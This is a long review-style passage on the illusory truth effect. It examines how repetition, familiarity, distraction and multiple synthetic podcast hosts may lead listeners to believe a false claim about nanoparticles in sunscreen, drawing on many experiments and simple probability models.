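Most of these experiments use statements that people can't check against what they know. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues, found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted participants' own knowledge. Researchers had long assumed that repetition would not help a claim that people knew to be false, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Earlier work had measured knowledge after the exposure phase, which might have altered the answers. In *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods* (2020), Fazio measured it beforehand and still found the effect. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019), Fazio, Rand and Pennycook extended the finding to claims that hardly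 anyone would accept.

The 2015 article also compared two models of how knowledge and fluency combine. In one, people search their memory first and turn to fluency only if they find no answer. In the other, people who find a statement fluent call it true without searching at all. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, F the chance that she relies on fluency, and G the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The chance that she calls a false statement true is then:

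- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In an invented example, a person very likely knows that a statement is false (K = 0.9, G = 0.5), and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, repetition raises the chance that she calls the statement true from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, the chance rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. The order therefore matters a great deal for well-known facts, but it makes no difference when she knows nothing about the subject. K is then zero, and both models give a rise from 55% to 65%.

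Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model. Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer argue in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) that the comparison was unfair because the knowledge-first model had more unknown quantities than the data could determine and assumed that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. When they corrected both problems and reanalysed seven earlier datasets, the two models did about equally well. They also doubted that participants had known all the "known" falsehoods. One of the 2015 criteria had required only 60% of a separate group to answer correctly.

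They then ran two experiments to test which model fitted better. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and wildly implausible ones. Repetition made all three kinds seem truer, with effect sizes of 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 respectively. The knowledge-first model fitted these results and the fluency-first model did not. In the second, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a helpful hint explained that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but neither model fitted well.

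Shechter and Klauer have the better case on well-known facts, but their own results show only partial protection, because repetition made even the implausible falsehoods seem slightly more true. The gain could look small partly because the effect of repetition may be hard to detect when hardly anyone calls a statement true. Reviewers still read the evidence differently. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, conclude that repetition raises belief even in implausible claims, while Ye and colleagues note that it has not done so reliably for extremely implausible ones.

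The dispute makes little practical difference for the sunscreen claim. Few listeners know enough about nanoparticles to retrieve an answer, so under either model repetition can make the claim seem true to them. A dermatologist who heard the same episode would be much safer under the model in which knowledge comes first, at least as long as she thought to use what she knew.

### When familiarity is a fair cue

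It is often reasonable to treat familiarity as a sign of truth. Take 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and suppose that 60 of the true ones feel familiar but only 30 of the false ones do, because people repeat what they have found to be right. Of the 90 familiar claims, 60 are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same reasoning:

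P(true | familiar) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

If true claims are familiar 60% of the time and false claims 30% of the time, a listener who starts out 50% confident in a claim is right to move to 67% on finding it familiar. The ratio of 60 to 30 justifies the move, not how familiar the claim feels. If false claims were also familiar 60% of the time, familiarity would not be evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 50%.

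Automated repetition can close that gap. Suppose automated shows pick up three in seven of the false claims, familiar or not, and repeat them until everyone recognises them. The number of familiar falsehoods then rises from 30 to 60. If the shows favoured falsehoods even more strongly, so that 75 became familiar, a familiar claim would be true only 44% of the time, and listeners would have reason to treat familiarity as a warning.

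Repetition can make familiarity a less reliable sign of truth even when it doesn't favour falsehoods. If the shows also repeat three in seven of the true claims, about 77 true claims become familiar alongside the 60 false ones, and familiarity justifies only 56% confidence that a claim is true. Even a network that accurately rewrites local newspapers could contribute, because a claim's familiarity would depend less on whether people found it worth repeating.

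*Examining the Role of Social Information*, a dissertation, reports five experiments with trustworthy and untrustworthy sources in which statements seemed more believable when people encountered them again. This suggests that people may not adequately discount what they hear from poor sources. Someone half-listening to an unfamiliar show may not even have formed a view of its reliability.

### One voice taken for many

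Repetition also makes an opinion seem more widely held. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, told 177 students about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land. Some students read one supportive comment from a man named Jim. Others read three supportive comments, either all from Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. All the students then estimated what share of the state's homeowners favoured preservation. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from different people.

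Weaver and colleagues conclude that, across their experiments, one repeated voice came to 90% of three separate voices. That figure appears to compare the estimates themselves (66% and 72%), rather than their increases over the 57% that followed a single comment. Jim's repetition added 9 points and the three speakers added 15, so by that measure one man had about 60% of the influence of three. In a smaller experiment about hiring a chief executive at the music company Napster, a repeated voice had about as much influence as three people.

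The students might have reasoned that Jim would not keep making his point unless others agreed. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues showed another group an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. For some, the same email appeared three times on the page, as if the software had duplicated it. Estimates of support within the party rose from 38% to 44%. The rise remained among participants who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one author, so people can know they have read the same thing three times and still judge it more popular.

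The researchers attributed the effect of repetition to familiarity, and a further experiment gave some direct support for this. Students who had read Jim's opinion three times were quicker to recognise related words, such as "tree" and "nature", than students who had read it once. But the difference in speed accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on their estimates of homeowners' support, so either the measure was crude or something besides familiarity also affected the estimates.

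Already knowing a group's opinion kept repetition from changing students' estimates of it, though not for long. Repeated calls for a more moderate line on abortion did not change students' estimates of opinion in the Republican Party, whose position they already knew. At Princeton, where most students opposed creating professional schools, three comments in favour from one student did not immediately change estimates of campus opinion. When students first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, the same three comments raised their estimates of support. Weaver and colleagues suggest that the opinion still felt familiar after students had forgotten why.

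These experiments measured what people thought others believed, which can differ from what they believed themselves. In a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, students who saw one person give three arguments for compulsory exams were no more persuaded than students who saw one argument. But people use popularity as a sign of truth, and repetition can make a statement seem popular even when the wording and speaker stay the same. *Illusory Consensus Effect* (Sutton, 2025) describes more recent work by Jalbert and Pillai in which repeating information led people to overestimate how many others believed it and how many already knew it.

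The students who read Jim's comments could see that one man was speaking, and they estimated less support than students who read comments from three people. A listener who hears the sunscreen claim from four AI hosts can't tell that the voices share a source, so even someone who ignored familiarity and carefully counted speakers would count too many.

Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose each independent speaker who makes a claim doubles the odds that it is true. Four such speakers would raise its probability from 50% to 94%. If all four hosts repeat the output of one model, they count as one source, and the probability should rise to 67% at most. Human hosts also copy from one another, so four of them would rarely justify the full 94%. But they can disagree or decline to repeat something that sounds wrong, whereas a producer can have any number of synthetic hosts read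 the same claim.

Telling listeners that the hosts share one author might help, but the experiment with the duplicated email suggests that it would not remove the whole effect. Weaver and colleagues' students read printed comments on a single page, so experiments with human listeners are needed to find out how far the results hold for synthetic voices on several shows, days apart. Simulated listeners would be cheaper but could give misleading results, since GPT-5-nano, one of the language models that Bouleimen and colleagues tested, did not rate repeated claims as any truer.

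## What changes when attention is on something else

A distracted listener is less able to object to a false claim but also less able to understand it, so distraction could make the claim either more or less convincing. Experiments support both predictions, but they differ greatly in how they distracted people.

### Reading without judging

The classic evidence that less involvement strengthens belief comes from Hawkins and Hoch (1992), who ran three experiments with trivia about consumer products. According to Hassan and Barber, some participants first rated how easy each statement was to understand, while others rated how true it was. Repetition later raised truth ratings more among those who had rated ease of understanding. Participants who felt that a statement "rings a bell" were more likely to judge it true. The effect also grew when participants with low involvement rehearsed the statements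 by rote, which increased familiarity without prompting evaluation.

Hassan and Barber take Hawkins and Hoch's result as a sign that inattention strengthens the effect of repetition. They suggest that boredom and mind-wandering may have made the effect larger in their own hour-long sessions. But Hawkins and Hoch changed what participants did with the statements and didn't draw their attention away. Rating how easy a statement is to understand requires reading it and trying to understand it, and rehearsing a statement by rote takes more attention than most people give a podcast.

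The same problem affects the much larger body of evidence that Ye and colleagues pooled. They sorted experiments by what participants did in the exposure phase:

| Task in the exposure phase | Effect size (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether each statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| An irrelevant task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Passive processing | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |

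"Passive processing" meant reading or listening to the statements with nothing else to do, or at most nodding or shaking one's head. This differs from background exposure, such as a podcast playing in the kitchen. The irrelevant tasks also kept participants' attention on the statements, for example by having them rate how interesting or funny a statement was or guess its author's gender. The small difference between 0.42 and 0.47 is therefore weak evidence about distraction, and it could easily be due to chance. However, people who judge truth at the first encounter clearly show much less of the effect.

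In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with claims about invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, such as "this product's nutrients help reduce tiredness", and then solved ten sums. When they later rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones, they rated the repeated claims as truer. In the second experiment, 519 other people judged whether each claim was true when they first saw it, and they later rated the old and new claims about equally true. Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim sometimes store a "true" or "false" tag with it and later rely on that tag instead of on how familiar the claim feels.

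This protection fades. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect of repetition returned after a week, even though participants had judged the statements at first. Ye and colleagues put the limit of the protection at about two days. A listener who doubts the sunscreen claim at first could therefore find it familiar and fairly credible a week later.

Bell and colleagues asked everyone to take part alone, in a quiet place free of distractions. Their first group paid attention and still found the repeated claims more believable, so distraction isn't necessary for the effect. Few people judge the truth of every sentence in a podcast, even when they are listening closely. If a listener wasn't going to question the sunscreen claim anyway, distraction should mainly make her less likely to understand it.

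### Counting vowels while reading

Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, tested distraction more directly by giving participants a secondary task. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that distraction would strengthen the effect by making people less sceptical. Most of their results suggested that distraction weakened it.

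In the exposure phase, participants saw 18 trivia claims. Each claim appeared alone for three seconds, then one word was underlined and participants had to say whether that word had fewer than three vowels. A control group read each claim for ten seconds. After ten minutes of unrelated reading, everyone rated the truth of the 18 old claims and 18 new ones on a six-point scale.

In both phases of the first experiment, some of the 132 participants counted vowels, and others decided whether the underlined thing was bigger than a shoebox. Neither task reliably changed the effect of repetition. The second experiment, with 181 online workers, and the third, with 162 students, used only the vowel task and varied when people did it. The table shows how many points higher participants rated repeated claims than new ones.

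| When participants counted vowels | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Exposure phase only | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Test phase only | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both phases | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A task in the exposure phase alone cut the effect by about half in the second experiment and by about two-fifths in the third. These reductions are uncertain because each group had only about 40 to 50 people. The intervals that Ly and colleagues give for each group imply a reduction of 0.32 points in the second experiment (95% interval about −0.08 to 0.72) and 0.49 in the third (about −0.01 to 0.99). Pooling the two gives a reduction of about 0.39 (0.08 to 0.70). So the task probably weakens the effect, but it is unclear by how much. Oddly, the first experiment found no reduction, even though its participants had a task in both phases, which produced the largest drop in the other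 two experiments.

Reading time may explain part of the difference. The control group had ten seconds with each claim, while the others had three seconds before they started counting vowels and then as long as the counting took. Ly and colleagues point out that participants who counted vowels only in the test phase had the full ten seconds and still showed a smaller effect than the control group. Reading time therefore can't explain every reduction, but it could have contributed to the one among participants who counted vowels in the exposure phase.

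Poor understanding is a less convincing explanation for the drop among people who counted vowels only in the test phase, because they had first read every claim without distraction. Perhaps looking for vowels makes any sentence harder to take in, so familiar ones no longer feel easy. If so, a listener who hears the sunscreen claim again while busy may be less swayed by its familiarity than one who has time to notice it.

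Participants who did better on the secondary task also showed a larger effect of repetition, though the correlation was modest, averaging 0.25 across these experiments and an earlier one. In the first two experiments, the more accurate participants showed about as large an effect as people with no secondary task, and the reduction came mainly from those who did badly. Ly and colleagues suggest that some people have enough capacity to count vowels and take in the claim as well. The less accurate participants may instead have been careless about everything, including reading. Either way, a task that leaves a person plenty of spare attention may not weaken the effect much.

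The vowel task differs from background listening in that everyone had three seconds to read the claim before the task began, whereas podcast listeners are often already doing something else when they hear a claim. The task also pointed to a word inside the claim, so participants kept looking at the sentence. Writing an email during a podcast would presumably interfere more with understanding a claim than the vowel task did, and washing up might interfere less. Ly and colleagues suggest testing people who read one thing while listening to another, as many do when they scroll through a feed with a podcast playing.

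People are probably more distracted at home than in a laboratory, so comparing online and laboratory experiments gives a rough check on the effect of everyday distraction. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.40 online and 0.31 face to face, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't suggest that ordinary distractions greatly weaken the effect, although online experiments also differ from laboratory ones in other ways.

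### Catching only the topic

A distracted listener may catch "nanoparticles in sunscreen" but miss what the host says about them. A 1985 experiment by the psychologist Ian Begg and colleagues, described by Ly and colleagues, suggests that catching only the topic could still make a later claim about it seem slightly truer. Some participants first saw a topic, such as "Hen's body temperature", while others saw the full claim that the temperature was about 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Seeing the topic made the full claim seem truer later, but by less than seeing the claim itself.

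In *The evasive truth*, Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found that repeatedly flashing topics on a screen did not lead people to rate claims about them as truer than claims about new topics. Each of the 20 topics appeared ten times, for 30 milliseconds at a time. The result was the same in a group of 36 people who could see the topics and in another group for whom a row of Xs straight after each topic made it hard to see.

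The experiment can't show that people must take in a claim consciously for it to have an effect. Neither the visible topics nor the masked ones had an effect, so the result can't be attributed to masking. Some people in the masked group also reported seeing the topics fairly well. Sasaki and colleagues add that few researchers have studied the effect of repetition in Japan, where they ran the experiment, so they can't rule out that it is weaker there. Nobody in either group saw a complete claim before the test phase, whereas a podcast listener hears whole sentences, even if she doesn't follow all of them.

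If hearing the phrase "nanoparticles in sunscreen" made later statements about them seem truer, it should do so equally for the claim that they are harmless and the claim that they are dangerous. Someone who half-hears a podcast might then be more willing to believe the next thing she hears about sunscreen, whichever side it takes.

### Speech in the ignored ear

When people concentrate on one voice, they take in very little of another. In the standard experiment, participants hear a different voice in each ear and repeat one aloud as it speaks, a task called shadowing. When their own name is spoken in the ear they are ignoring, about a third remember hearing it, according to *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, a review of this research. Those who noticed their name made more shadowing errors or fell further behind in the seconds afterwards, while those who missed it did not. So the listeners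 who remembered their name had briefly switched their attention to the other voice.

The review concludes that people need attention to store what they hear in long-term memory, but that they probably process some meaning without it, since otherwise hearing their own name could not draw their attention. How much meaning they process seems to depend on the speed of the speech. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* describes a 1984 experiment by Eich in which the meaning of words in the ignored ear affected how participants responded to them later. The voice read only 85 words a minute, slowly enough for people to listen in without disturbing their shadowing. Wood and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same effect at that speed, but not at 170 words a minute, which is closer to normal speech.

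These experiments tested memory for words and names, not belief. But a claim can seem familiar later only if it leaves some trace in memory, and ignored speech at a normal speaking rate seems to leave little. So a listener who is deep in conversation is unlikely to come to believe what a podcast host said, apart from anything she heard when her attention switched to the podcast.

Shadowing is much more demanding than washing up because it requires listening and speaking at the same time. A person at the sink can turn her attention to the podcast whenever something interests her, and she loses almost nothing by doing so. A mother whose child burns easily, for example, may hear "sunscreen" and start listening. The people a claim matters to most are probably the most likely to notice it, but they also have the most reason to think it over.

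Noise can interfere with understanding even when a person is trying to listen. Participants in *Failing to get the gist of what's being said* had to remember spoken material, and background noise made it harder for them to grasp how the words fitted together. Someone listening over a running tap might similarly hear "sunscreen" and "dangerous" but miss that the host was describing a myth.

These findings should apply to synthetic speech if it is as clear as human speech, although the experiments above did not compare the two. When hosts hardly pause between sections, as Inception Point AI's hosts did, listeners have few breaks in which to catch up if their attention has wandered, or to object if they are following.

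### Whether understanding begins as believing

The strongest version of the idea that distraction increases belief comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who drew on a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* describes the difference using memory tags. On the Cartesian model, a statement in memory can be tagged "true", tagged "false" or left untagged. On Gilbert's Spinozan model, a person treats an untagged statement as true, so anything that interrupts the tagging leaves her believing it.

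Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox". The word "true" or "false" followed each statement. On some trials a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it as fast as they could. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, give the share of statements that participants later labelled correctly:

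| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption hurt memory only for false statements, as Gilbert's model predicts. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) then showed that such mistakes could affect decisions. Participants read crime reports with the false statements in red, then recommended a prison term. Some also had to search for the digit 5 in a row of moving numbers while reading. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay about the research, gives some of the averages. Busy participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Participants who were not busy recommended 6.03 years in the first case and 7.03 in the second.

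*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) applies this model to AI and suggests that people who look for health information online under stress or time pressure may never get beyond accepting it automatically. If Gilbert is right, listening to a podcast while washing up is close to the worst case, because the listener can follow most sentences but has little capacity left to reject them.

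However, Gilbert's results depend heavily on the kind of statement. Hasson and colleagues pointed out that learning that a tica is not a fox tells you almost nothing, so you can only remember it by storing "a tica is a fox" with a mental note that it is false. Learning that someone does not own a television is more informative, because it suggests what kind of person they are. Hasson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 students and both kinds of statement, and interruption made students misremember falsehoods as true only when the falsehoods were uninformative.

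In a second experiment, 16 students read statements about people and then had to recognise a related word as quickly as possible. After reading that someone thinks things turn out for the best, for example, they might see "optimist". They were faster when they knew the statement was true than when they did not yet know whether it was true. If understanding were the same as believing, there should have been no difference. Both experiments were small, but they suggest that people can hold a statement in mind without accepting it.

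Plausibility also affects whether people believe a statement. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains that on Gilbert's account it should have no influence on initial belief, because people accept a statement before they assess it. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook falsehoods for truths more often than truths for falsehoods. When they were implausible, people more often mistook truths for falsehoods.

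In other experiments, including some in *You don't have to believe* (Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, 2009), reading a false statement interfered with giving a positive response in an unrelated task. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) take this to mean that people can reject some falsehoods automatically. This requires some relevant knowledge, which few listeners have about nanoparticles.

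In the version of the crime experiment closest to a podcast, Pantazi and colleagues played 74 students recorded reports in which a man and a woman took turns to speak, and told them which voice was giving false information. Half the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false statements influenced both groups' judgments of the criminals, with an effect size of 0.48 among students who were counting and 0.57 among those who were not, a difference well within what chance would produce. Counting made students worse at remembering which statements were true, false or new, but it did not make the false statements more persuasive.

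This weakens Gilbert's account of distraction, but it is hardly reassuring, because even students who were only listening were swayed by a voice they knew to be unreliable. Pantazi and colleagues think the students understood at the time that the statements were false, but later remembered the content without remembering that it was false. When the researchers presented the statements one by one instead of as part of a story, participants no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than they mistook true ones for false. Podcasts present claims within stories and conversation, so experiments with lists of trivia may understate how easily listeners lose track of what was false.

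The experiment is weaker as a test of distraction, because students had to listen to the words to count verb forms, and they caught about 70% of the forms. A second version used written reports and a visual search for digits, which had less to do with the text, and again found no effect of distraction. But it included only 43 people, and those given the search task responded correctly on just 18% of trials, so they may have largely given up on it and concentrated on reading.

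*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* sets out another argument for the Spinozan model. People who take in information while they are busy later use it as a premise when they reason about other things, as they normally do with beliefs. That would be good evidence that distracted people sometimes acquire beliefs, but it doesn't show that understanding always produces them. Hasson and colleagues' results count against that part of Gilbert's claim.

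### Epistemic vigilance

Another objection to Gilbert comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that people could not have come to rely so heavily on one another's words if listeners believed everything they understood. Speakers often gain by misleading others, and listeners who accepted every statement would lose so much that they would do better to stop listening. Since people still listen, they must have some way of filtering what they hear.

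Sperber and colleagues describe two filters, one that checks the speaker's honesty and competence and another that checks how well the statement fits with what the listener already believes. They compare listeners to pedestrians on a busy street, who trust one another not to collide but notice quickly when somebody behaves oddly. On their view, a listener has to take a statement seriously for a moment to understand it, but doesn't have to believe it.

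The argument makes it likely that people have such filters, but it can't show how well the filters work when someone is busy. The filters also depend on what the listener knows. She needs some idea of who is speaking to judge the speaker, and an AI host may have a friendly voice, an invented biography and no record she could check. She also needs beliefs that a claim might contradict, so even a very vigilant person who knows nothing about nanoparticles could accept the sunscreen claim.

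### Strong and weak arguments

Experiments on persuasion suggest that distraction can make a message more or less persuasive, depending on what people would otherwise have thought. In Festinger and Maccoby's 1964 experiment, which Krugman cited, fraternity members who heard a speech attacking fraternities while watching an unrelated film came to agree with the speech more than members who watched the speaker. Students who did not belong to a fraternity, and so had less reason to argue with the speech, showed no such difference.

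Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, found that the effect of distraction depends on the strength of a message's arguments. Students listened to a message about university tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers increased the distraction by making the flashes more frequent. More distraction led to more agreement when the arguments were weak and less when they were strong. The likely reason is that distraction disrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise prompt, which are objections if the arguments are weak and approval if they are strong.

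Someone who is washing up might therefore find a poorly argued AI-generated episode more persuasive than someone who is sitting still would, as long as she can follow it. She would find a well-argued one less persuasive, whether or not it was true. But the students in both experiments had reason to care about the subject and could easily think of something to say about it. A listener with no view on nanoparticles has fewer thoughts to disrupt, so distraction should affect her less, whether the arguments are strong or weak.

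### A simple model

Much of this evidence fits together if distraction lowers two chances at different rates. Let U be the chance that a listener understands the claim, and E the chance that she evaluates it once she has understood it. If evaluation always leads her to reject a false claim, the claim gets through only when she understands it and doesn't evaluate it:

effect = U × (1 − E)

This is an illustration that nobody has tested, and the numbers below are invented.

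| Attention to the podcast | U | E | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: writing an email | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Middle: washing up | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| High: listening closely and critically | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Listeners are most likely to believe a claim when they are partly distracted. Someone washing dishes is somewhat less likely to understand the claim than a close, critical listener, but much less likely to evaluate it. Someone writing an email hardly ever evaluates it either, but only because she seldom understands it.

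The peak in the middle depends on the close listener being critical. If she pays full attention but rarely questions what she hears, so that U is 0.95 and E is 0.10, the effect is 0.86, and any distraction that impairs her understanding will probably lower it. Ly and colleagues' control group was in roughly this position, since they read each claim without distraction and were not asked to judge it until later. This could explain why a secondary task weakened the effect in two of their experiments, while Festinger and Maccoby found that distraction made a message more persuasive to fraternity members who wanted to argue with it.

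Evaluation doesn't always end in rejection, though. Let A be the chance that a listener who evaluates the claim accepts it anyway. Then:

effect = U × [(1 − E) + E × A]

If an argument is so weak that everyone who thinks about it rejects it, A is 0 and the results are the same as in the table. If it is so strong that everyone accepts it, A is 1, the effect equals U, and distraction can only reduce the effect. Petty, Wells and Brock found this pattern. A listener who knows little about the subject might accept the sunscreen claim half the time after thinking about it. The effect is then 0.62 for the close, critical listener and 0.63 for the woman at the sink, so washing up would make almost no difference.

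The model treats understanding as all or nothing, although people may catch only the topic. It also treats a rejected claim as harmless, although the effect of repetition can return within a week, and students in a study by Pantazi and colleagues were swayed by statements they knew to be false. Nor can it explain why counting vowels only during the test phase weakened the effect. To test the model properly, researchers could play the same synthetic podcast to people who were sitting still, washing up or answering email, check what they had understood, and ask them a week later what they thought was true.

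Repeated exposure could partly make up for low attention. Suppose someone writing emails has an independent 10% chance of understanding a claim each time a podcast episode repeats it. After ten episodes, the chance that she has understood it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A hundred AI hosts repeating the same claim could therefore convey it to people who hardly listen to any of them, provided that each listener plays several of those hosts and her attention sometimes returns to the podcast.

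## Whether a statement that seems true becomes a belief

When people rate a repeated statement as truer, they may have come to believe it, or it may only feel familiar at that moment.

Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, describe what would follow if familiarity were the whole explanation. Someone who heard a false statement would remember it, but she wouldn't revise other beliefs or make plans because of it. The memory would lead her to rate the statement as more likely to be true only when she saw it again and was asked to judge it, as in an experiment. A woman who heard while washing the dishes that sunscreen is dangerous would keep using it.

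*Truth by Repetition … without repetition* gives this view some support, because the effect of repetition on truth ratings in that study depended on whether people felt they recognised the statement. But the view is less reassuring than it sounds, because reminders are common. Mikell and Powell allow that a statement about similar concepts might be enough of a reminder, so a bottle labelled "no nanoparticles" could remind her of the claim at the pharmacy. The two views differ most about what happens when nothing reminds her, for example when she is packing for a holiday.

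### Looking for inferences

People who believe a premise should rate statements that follow from it as truer and statements that conflict with it as less true, even if they have never seen those statements. Lower ratings of the conflicting statements are the better evidence of belief, because familiarity could raise ratings but is unlikely to lower them.

Mikell and Powell describe three small studies that had already found such falls. Garcia-Marques and colleagues warned 58 people that half of the statements they would see were false. In an immediate test, statements that contradicted earlier ones seemed less true than new statements. Silva and colleagues found the same with 45 people, using contradictions worded differently from the earlier statements. Unkelbach and Rom also measured how quickly their 89 participants answered. The participants responded faster to contradictions than to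 new statements but rated them as less true, so fluency alone can't explain the result.

On this evidence, a listener who has just heard that the nanoparticles in sunscreen are dangerous should find the claim that they are harmless slightly less credible. However, the last two studies did not warn participants that some statements might be false, so participants may reasonably have taken everything they read as fact.

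Mikell and Powell gave that warning and used less obvious conflicts. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history, each with a false premise. In 12 pairs, the premise implied the other statement, which was also false. For example, if the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, it would have taken place during both world wars. In the other 12 pairs, the premise conflicted with a true statement. For example, they paired the claim that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 with the fact that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

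The Columbia statement doesn't mention astronauts or deaths, so to see the conflict, a person has to know or assume that Columbia had a crew, realise that the crew would have died when it broke up, and notice that 2003 came after 1986. Someone who had come to believe the premise should rate the Columbia statement as less true, whereas mere familiarity with the topic would, if anything, lead someone to rate it as truer.

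In the first experiment, most participants judged whether each premise was true when they first saw it. They then answered some reasoning puzzles and rated old premises, new premises and the partner statements. They might have felt pressure to answer a partner statement consistently after calling its premise true, so people in the second experiment rated how interesting the premises were instead. That experiment also tested all the partner statements before any premise. In the third, people chose which of two statements the average person would find more believable, and were reminded each time that either could be false. The total of 1,020 participants excludes people in the third experiment who suspected a hidden purpose.

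The analysis separated two effects. Exposure could raise ratings of any related statement, while implication raised ratings of statements that followed from the premise and lowered ratings of those that conflicted with it. The figures below are regression coefficients, not points on the rating scale, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows add or subtract the two effects.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
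|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of implication | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| General effect of exposure | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.29) | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24) |
| Net change if the statement follows | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Net change if it conflicts | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.02 |

These effects are small. Mikell and Powell also ran a simpler analysis that sorted answers into "true" and "false". They estimated that if half of people would otherwise call a statement true, the share after reading a premise that implied it would be about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third. The interval for the effect in the third experiment included zero.

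In the first experiment, participants rated the premises they had seen as hardly truer than new ones. This is odd, because if they had come to believe the premises, this effect of repetition should have been at least as visible as the effect on the partner statements. Judging truth at the first encounter usually weakens the effect of repetition, which may explain why it was so small, but pressure to be consistent could still have caused the effect on the partner statements. The second experiment is more convincing because it removed that pressure and both effects appeared at a similar size.

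In the third experiment, ratings of conflicting statements barely fell, so the effect of implication came almost entirely from higher ratings of statements that followed from a premise. That is evidence of inference only if familiarity would have raised both kinds equally. Mikell and Powell checked that the two kinds shared about as many words with their premises (medians of 19% and 21%), which makes an equal rise plausible but doesn't establish it.

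Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, found that people rated a conclusion as truer when it followed from several statements they had read earlier, but also when they had drawn it from such statements by mistake. To illustrate, someone who reads that Ann is a friend of Bea and Bea is a friend of Cath might wrongly conclude that Ann is a friend of Cath. Some apparent inferences may therefore come from loosely linked ideas instead of reasoning. In either case, the effect would extend to claims that the podcast never made.

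A podcast host presents a claim as fact, unlike these quizzes. In the first experiment, about 100 people were told that all the premises were facts, and the effect of implication was 0.53 for them, three times as large as for those who took the quiz. A listener who trusts a synthetic host might fall somewhere between the two groups. But she would first have to take in the whole premise, and Mikell and Powell excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

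### Opinions and unwelcome claims

Podcast hosts offer opinions as well as facts. Researchers have often cited a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues as proof that repetition makes opinions seem truer. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) point out in *That's just like, your opinion, man* that the experiment's key result was not statistically significant and that it never tested opinions separately. They ran three experiments with 552 people.

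In the first two studies, participants began by deciding from the wording whether each statement was a fact or an opinion. One opinion was that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. Repetition raised ratings of false factual claims from 3.84 to 4.33 on a seven-point scale, but ratings of opinions went from 3.99 to 3.93. Ratings of political opinions, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents to violent crime, hardly changed either.

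Opinions that participants had correctly labelled as opinions even seemed less true when repeated, at 3.78 in the first experiment. This reversal may be an artefact, because people probably mistake an opinion for a fact more often when they agree with it. Removing those cases would lower the average for repeated opinions even if repetition had no effect.

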